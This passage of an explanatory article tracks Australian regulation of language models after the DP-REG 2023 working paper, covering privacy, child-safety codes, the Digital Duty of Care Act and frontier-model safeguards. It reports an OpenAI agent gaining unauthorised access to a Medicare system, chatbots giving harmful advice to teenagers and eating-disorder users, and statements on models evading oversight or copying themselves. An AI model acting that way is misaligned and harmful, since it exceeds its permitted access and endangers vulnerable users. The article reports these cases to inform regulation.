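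In 2025 the OAIC closed its inquiries into I-MED, a large radiology provider that had supplied patients' scans to train a diagnostic AI model, because it was satisfied that I-MED had adequately removed identifying details first. Scraping from overseas has been harder to deal with. In 2021 the OAIC found that the American company Clearview AI had broken the law by scraping Australians' faces from the web for a facial recognition service, and ordered it to stop and delete the images. In August 2024 the Privacy Commissioner decided that further action against Clearview wasn't worth the resources, without confirming that it had complied. Neither case involved an LLM, but both are relevant to how developers can lawfully obtain training data.

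### Changes to the Privacy Act

Parliament amended the Privacy Act in late 2024, and since 10 June 2025 people have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy. The invasion must be intentional or reckless, so the right would be hard to use against a developer whose chatbot accidentally made a false statement.

From 10 December 2026, organisations must say in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. The review of the Act had proposed a stronger measure, a right to ask how a particular decision was made. The OAIC also has until 10 December 2026 to make a Children's Online Privacy Code.

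The government's next set of reforms could matter more for LLMs. The law firm Lander & Rogers noted in 2026 that the proposals include a "fair and reasonable" test for handling personal information. As the review had described it, the test would apply even if a person had agreed. This would partly address the weakness in the 2023 regime that people can't meaningfully agree to uses of data they don't understand. Courts and the OAIC would also have to decide when training a model on scraped text is fair, which would be difficult.

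### Manipulation, abuse and My AI

eSafety's part of the paper covered harms that were mostly older than LLMs but that LLMs could make cheaper or more personal. An abuser could generate large numbers of different insulting messages, which are harder to filter than copies of the same one. A model could also write for an adult who is pretending to be a child, or keep up the false persona of someone who intends to blackmail a victim with sexual images. DP-REG said that people had already used LLMs in these ways, but its endnotes cite eSafety's general fact sheets on grooming, false identities and sexual extortion. For the claim that LLMs can write terrorist propaganda, it cited the European police agency Europol.

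The regulators thought chatbots could manipulate people by adapting to each reply. Later evidence suggests this is not mainly how they influence people. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with 19 LLMs. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The models were most persuasive when they gave many facts and figures, and changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

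DP-REG's example of manipulation was an eating disorder chatbot, but the article it cited is about a Belgian user of an app called Chai. DP-REG's description better fits Tessa, which the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States withdrew in May 2023 after the chatbot gave users advice on losing weight. Tessa originally gave prewritten answers, and its supplier later added generative AI. DP-REG listed better detection of harmful material, help with digital skills and helpline chatbots for young people as benefits, though the Tessa case complicates the last of these.

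The main example was My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat placed at the top of its users' message lists. Snap said that 150 million of Snapchat's 750 million users had used it between its general release on 20 April 2023 and 11 June. According to DP-REG, My AI had told teenagers how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana, and helped a user who said she was 13 plan how to deceive her parents about meeting a 31-year-old man.

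Both examples come from one *Washington Post* article of 14 March, five weeks before the general release, and the testers were adults posing as teenagers. The tests showed what My AI could say to a child, but not how often children received such answers or whether Snap had fixed the problem by April. The findings were still serious because of the scale of the release. If only one user in 10,000 received harmful advice, that would be 15,000 people.

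The British privacy regulator investigated whether Snap had properly assessed the risks to children before launching My AI, and closed the investigation in May 2024 after Snap carried out a fuller assessment. In January 2025 the United States Federal Trade Commission referred a complaint about the chatbot to the Department of Justice.

### From voluntary design to binding codes

DP-REG recommended Safety by Design as the main protection. It said that before release, developers should use red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and violet-teaming, in which they also use the model to build defences against the harms they find. It also called for regular stress tests by diverse teams, well-resourced safety staff, ways for users to report problems and get help immediately, and external audits. It said services open to children should check users' ages and put children's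 interests first.

The list also included digital watermarking. In one method for text, the software makes certain tokens slightly more likely to be sampled, and a detector later looks for an unusually large number of them. A scammer can avoid the watermark by rewording the text or using a model without one, so watermarking is more useful for labelling the output of cooperative companies than for catching determined abusers.

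The search engine code of September 2023 made a few protections compulsory. eSafety had been dissatisfied with an earlier draft from industry associations because it didn't adequately cover generative AI. The final version, in force from March 2024, required search companies to reduce the risk of their services giving access to AI-generated illegal material. It also required them to prevent their AI features from returning search results containing child sexual abuse material, and to tell people when they were using one of these features. The code applied to an AI summary on a search page, but not to a separate chatbot app.

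Standards that took effect in December 2024 extended similar duties to apps and websites, including some generative AI services and platforms that distribute models. In September 2025, eSafety warned a British company under these standards because its "nudify" services turned photographs of people into fake nudes. The company then withdrew the services from Australia.

All of these rules dealt with illegal or extreme material, so they didn't cover most of the My AI examples. In September 2025 eSafety registered codes on material legal for adults but unsuitable for children. According to The Star's *AI chatbots are 'clear danger' to kids, Australian watchdog says* (2025), Julie Inman Grant had heard of 10-year-olds engaging sexually with AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. These companions were largely unregulated at the time. Such reports don't show how common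 the problem was.

The codes began applying to companion chatbots on 9 March 2026, according to MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026). Providers must check users' ages before giving access to pornography, high-impact violence or self-harm material, and must prevent chatbots from having sexually explicit or self-harm conversations with minors, according to Digital Watch's *Australia introduces strict online child safety rules covering AI chatbots*. A breach can cost up to $49.5 million.

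eSafety had already begun to question the companies. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to Character.ai, Nomi, Chai and Chub.ai, asking how they protected children from sexual and self-harm material, as listed in Board Stewardship's *Australia Issues Legal Notices To AI Firms Under Online Safety Act*. Failure to answer could bring fines of up to $825,000 a day. Chai ran the app in the Belgian case that the working paper had cited by mistake. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issues legal notice to Chai Research* lists the matter as under investigation from March 2026.

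Older forms of the same harms continued alongside the new ones. In July 2026, eSafety reported significant gaps in how Apple, Meta, Google and others detected sexual extortion and child sexual abuse (Stanciuc, *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response to child sexual abuse*, 2026). The next month, the gaming platform Roblox gave eSafety a court-enforceable undertaking to prevent adults from contacting children without parental consent (The Straits Times, *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox*, 2026), a limit that helps whether a person or a model writes the messages.

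Age checks create a privacy problem because a service may have to collect sensitive evidence from adults to identify children. On 23 April 2026, eSafety and the OAIC signed a memorandum of understanding on sharing information and coordinating their work. The memorandum covers age checks under the codes, the minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, and related developments in AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner and Office of the Australian Information Commissioner signed a memorandum*.

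### The Digital Duty of Care Act

A statutory review concluded that online safety law had not kept pace with the online environment, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). The government released a draft bill in September 2026 and introduced the Digital Duty of Care Bill in October, and Parliament passed it on 25 November. The votes were 36 to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

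Under the codes, a provider follows measures set for its type of service. The new Act requires providers to look for foreseeable risks themselves and reduce them before people get hurt. According to Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, the Act will replace the codes and standards and will not cover low-risk services such as a café's website. In 2023, eSafety wanted oversight to begin earlier, and the Act largely achieves this. A company launching something like My AI would have to consider how it might harm children, even if no code mentioned that kind of product.

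The House added a provision on chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Services will have to protect children from this behaviour, but children may still use chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The provision will probably be difficult to apply because a homework assistant that remembers a child's name and offers encouragement shares some features with a companion chatbot. eSafety and the courts will have to decide when friendliness becomes simulated intimacy.

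The government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate and accepted several of their demands. People will be able to sue platforms that breach the duty, and an external body will handle complaints outside the courts. The maximum penalty rose from $109 million to as much as 5% of global revenue, which would be $5 billion for a company with revenue of $100 billion.

The opposition and the United States ambassador, David Brat, argued that vague definitions of harm and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Opposition senator Sarah Henderson complained of "undefined concepts of harm", according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since such penalties give companies an incentive to remove borderline material. But the Act excludes some material from the duty, and the Senate Environment and Communications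 Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discusses exclusions for public interest, religious and health material.

Others thought the duty was too narrow. Commenting on the September draft, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) pointed out that it defined a safe online environment in terms of harmful content and conduct. The duty was therefore unlikely to cover risks to elections or media freedom, which the European Union's Digital Services Act does address. If so, the law would still not cover most of the political misinformation that DP-REG described in 2023.

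Some of eSafety's new powers were in effect by early December 2026. The regulator can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites that people mainly use to make fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. The duty of care starts about a year after the Act passed, and the existing codes and standards apply until then. Opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the Act if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election, which could be only months after the duty begins.

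## Joint work and government policy on AI after the paper, 2024 to 2026

### The regulators' shared difficulties

Near its end, the working paper lists difficulties that all four regulators faced. Independent experts were scarce, companies kept evidence abroad, and rules could become outdated as the technology changed. It was also unclear how to divide responsibility among the companies behind a service. For example, a bank's chatbot might use an American developer's model that runs in a third company's data centre. If the chatbot gives a customer false information, the cause could be the model's training, the bank's instructions or an old document that the bank supplied.

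DP-REG thought LLMs were hard to audit because of their size, and that particular answers were hard to explain because of the many layers of calculation behind them. An auditor can still measure how often a model gives harmful answers without knowing why. But auditors must agree on what counts as harmful and how to test for it before anyone can compare their results, and DP-REG expected such agreement to be difficult across very different platforms.

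Some feared that machine-written submissions could swamp public consultations, as fake comments had done before. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 American consultation on internet regulation were fake, and LLMs could make such a campaign harder to spot.

DP-REG could ease some of these difficulties by pooling its members' knowledge and explaining who enforces which law. It couldn't compel a foreign developer to hand over evidence or open a model to auditors. Its members depended on their own statutes or new legislation for those powers.

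### Two more technology papers

DP-REG finished Working Paper 3 in August 2024 and released it on 19 September. It examines multimodal foundation models. Nickels (2024) explained in *Digital Platform Regulators Forum paper on Multimodal Foundation Models* that these models can process and produce images, audio and video as well as text. They turn pieces of an image or a recording into numbers, much as an LLM does with words, so a single network can learn how a photograph relates to its caption.

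The new paper fills some of the gaps in the 2023 account of the technology. It covers how developers build and fine-tune a model, and how software can screen a prompt before the model answers. The 2023 paper mentioned only a check on the finished text. Screening the prompt can stop a request for a fake nude of a named person before any image exists, while checking the output can catch a harmful image that came from an innocent-looking request.

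More usefully, Working Paper 3 sets out the applicable law regulator by regulator, whereas the 2023 paper had referred readers to the joint submission. This makes it easier for a company to find out which agency is responsible for what, but it doesn't fill the gaps between their responsibilities. A month later DP-REG told the government that the lack of requirements to disclose or label AI-generated material made harmful content more likely to spread, and that no regulator could deal with the problem alone.

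In September 2025 DP-REG published Working Paper 4, on immersive technologies such as virtual and augmented reality. The subject suits a joint study because a headset that records eye and body movements raises privacy questions for the OAIC, harassment in a virtual room concerns eSafety, and a headset maker's control over its app store concerns the ACCC.

### The guardrails proposal

On 5 September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The guardrails would also cover the most capable general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses. An employer that used AI to choose among job applicants, for example, would have to test the system, keep records, tell applicants about it and give them a way to challenge the result. The government offered three ways to turn the guardrails into law.

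| Option | Legislation | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amend existing laws one at a time | Existing regulators |
| 2 | Pass a framework law with common definitions and guardrails, and amend existing laws to apply it | Existing regulators |
| 3 | Pass one AI act for the whole economy | A new AI regulator, alongside existing ones |

In October, DP-REG supported Option 2 in principle and gave three objections to an AI act. AI was changing too quickly and unpredictably for a law about one technology to keep up. A separate regulator might duplicate existing work, for example by requiring platforms to report on matters they already reported to DP-REG's members. And people might not know whether, when or how they could complain to an AI regulator about a decision a company had made with AI.

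The first objection also applies to Option 2, since a framework law has to define AI too. The other two objections are more persuasive. Someone refused a bank loan can complain to the financial ombudsman without knowing whether AI played a part, but would need to know that before going to an AI regulator.

DP-REG wanted the framework to remove barriers to sharing information between regulators, build their technical skills and help direct complaints to the right agency. It pointed to the United Kingdom's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which has its own chief executive and staff, as a model.

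The regulators didn't comment on the substance of the guardrails and left that to any separate submissions. They did say that transparency and governance would do much less for public trust without accountability. Their support for Option 2 therefore concerns how to enforce guardrails and doesn't show what they thought of the ten the government had proposed.

### Existing law or an AI act

In November 2024 the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recommended Option 3, an economy-wide AI act, and wanted the act to explicitly list general-purpose models such as LLMs as high-risk. Ed Husic, who had launched the guardrails proposal as minister, called for an economy-wide act after losing the portfolio in 2025. The advocacy group Australians for AI Safety also called for one, and CHOICE had wanted economy-wide AI laws since 2023.

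Supporters of an AI act argue that it could place the same duties on developers in every sector before a product reaches the public. Existing laws often take effect only after harm occurs, a problem eSafety had described in its own field. An act would also avoid having to amend many statutes separately, which risks gaps and inconsistent definitions.

The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, took the opposite view. In August 2025 it urged the government to pause the guardrails until it had finished looking for gaps in existing law, and to treat AI-specific rules as a last resort because they could discourage investment. DP-REG's position was in between, since it opposed an AI act but wanted a framework law. Much of the disagreement is about whether the gaps in the law are few and specific to certain sectors, in which case amendments are enough, or whether most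 sectors lack the same protections.

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely on existing law. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, keeps established laws as the foundation and leaves each regulator responsible for harms in its own field. The chapter doesn't mention the mandatory guardrails and instead promotes voluntary guidance with six practices for organisations that adopt AI. The government thus relied on existing regulators, as DP-REG had asked, but without the framework law that was supposed to coordinate them.

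The plan responded to the regulators' need for independent expertise. The new AI Safety Institute would test AI systems and advise existing regulators, who would remain responsible for enforcement and report gaps in the law to the institute. Ayres (2025), the industry minister, said the institute would be able to assess AI's risks "dynamically over time". The Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering had both called for such a body, according to Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*.

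### The return of mandatory rules

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. The office would draft national standards, with legislation expected in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Computer Weekly reported that Albanese said Australia would be the first country to bring issues such as energy, copyright, employment and online safety into a single national framework for AI. A commentary from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, called the plan a good starting point but noted that nobody yet knew how, or how well, the government would carry it out.

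The following week Rowland, Wells and colleagues set out five areas of work for the government in *AI Consumer safety priorities*. Four were the digital duty of care, further privacy reform, workplace safety, and federal agencies' use of automated decisions. The fifth was options in consumer law for dealing with AI agents that shop for people and with surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses data about a customer to set the price. Fraser (2026) welcomed the renewed energy. None of the five revived the general guardrails for high-risk AI.

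A security incident then led the government to propose binding rules for the most advanced models. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, part of Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a review in September, after OpenAI disclosed the breach. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced mandatory safeguards for frontier AI companies operating in Australia, with a new regulator to enforce them.

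According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The review also recommended that the government consider criminal penalties for the most serious breaches and mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

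These rules would be narrower than the 2024 guardrails. The guardrails could have covered a small software company's recruitment tool, but such a tool wouldn't make the company a frontier developer. For the largest developers, the rules would address two difficulties that DP-REG identified in 2023. Independent evaluation would let outsiders examine models, and compulsory notification would make the government less dependent on evidence that companies keep overseas.

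The new regulator also revives DP-REG's concern about duplication. If a frontier model exposes personal information, its developer may have to notify both the new regulator and the OAIC. In *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, Neely (2026) described the result as separate duties, each with its own timetable. A consultation paper in September had already proposed safety conditions for training frontier models and rules for data centres of 30 megawatts or more. The safeguards announced in November still need legislation.

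### Extinction risk and present harms

In 2023 the regulators gave the risk of human extinction only two short paragraphs. They mentioned a statement the Center for AI Safety published that May. Its signatories, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DP-REG replied that focusing on this "theoretical" risk might make current technology seem more powerful than it was and could distract from "more immediate and tangible" risks.

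The only source for this reply was Matteo Wong's 2023 article in *The Atlantic*, *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy*. Wong argued that technology companies' warnings of catastrophe were distracting people from harms their products had already caused. Company leaders do have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but the signatories also included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were not running AI companies. People who share their concern argue that waiting for clear evidence of an extreme risk could leave too little time to prevent it. They also say that some measures, such as independent testing, help with both extreme risks and existing harms.

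Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments are better evidence than the single article DP-REG cited, but they measured public opinion, so they don't rule out that governments with limited staff and money might neglect present harms.

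The Australian government has taken extreme risks more seriously than the working paper did. The Bletchley Declaration, which it signed three weeks before the paper came out, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul in May 2024, Australia joined a ministerial statement that discussed models able to evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. Neither document is legally binding. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said in the National AI Plan that national security agencies were working with partner countries on emerging threats, including the possible development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks).

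According to Rowland and colleagues, by July 2026 the AI Safety Institute had begun testing frontier systems and had arranged research with the national science agency, CSIRO, on alignment, which means making AI act as people intend. It had also completed a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks of several AI agents interacting. The Gradient Institute's Bill Simpson-Young had advised DP-REG on the 2023 paper.

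The Medicare breach was a real case in Australia of an AI agent going where it had no permission to go, which makes the distinction between theoretical and present risks harder to maintain. It provides little evidence about the chance of extinction.

### The work programme and memorandum of 2026

DP-REG's work programme for 2026 lists no new paper on AI, although understanding AI remains one of the forum's priorities. DP-REG planned panel discussions with outside experts and skill-sharing sessions for staff. These could reduce its reliance on industry for technical knowledge. It also planned to explore joint statements and coordinated responses to urgent issues.

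The regulators' most concrete project is to look for disputes with digital platforms that fall outside every complaints scheme, including the government's planned arrangement for scams. Under that arrangement, part of the Scams Prevention Framework, people will be able to take unresolved scam complaints about banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. The project isn't specifically about AI, but it could help people who have a problem with a chatbot and don't know which agency to approach.

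The members also signed a cooperation agreement, DP-REG's *Memorandum of Understanding*. The ACCC signed on 28 May 2026, eSafety on 29 May, the ACMA on 1 June and the OAIC on 2 June, when the agreement took effect. A member may share information if the law allows it, the recipient agrees to receive it, and the member reasonably believes that sharing it would help another member regulate platforms or serve the forum's aims. For example, if the ACCC learned during a scam investigation that a chatbot was exposing customers' details, it could offer the evidence to the OAIC. The members can also train staff together, exchange staff temporarily and publish joint material.

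The memorandum creates no binding legal or financial obligations. A member can refuse a request for information for any reason, unless the law requires it to share, and can leave the agreement with 14 days' notice. Existing secrecy laws still apply, so the memorandum can't remove the legal barriers to information sharing that DP-REG had wanted a framework law to reduce. It is useful mainly for the procedures it sets. Each agency names a contact officer, requests must explain how the recipient will use the information, and the recipient must respect any conditions attached to it.

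### The paper's influence

There are few traceable uses of the 2023 paper by parliament, scholars or other regulators. The clearest are by the DP-REG regulators themselves, who cited it in their guardrails submission as part of their joint work on AI and continued the series with Working Paper 3.

This is not surprising for a paper that proposed no reforms and contained no original data. A scholar interested in one of its examples would normally cite the original source. In the National AI Plan, the government relies on existing law, which matches the advice in the joint submission. However, the Productivity Commission had given similar advice more recently, so the match is weak evidence of DP-REG's influence.
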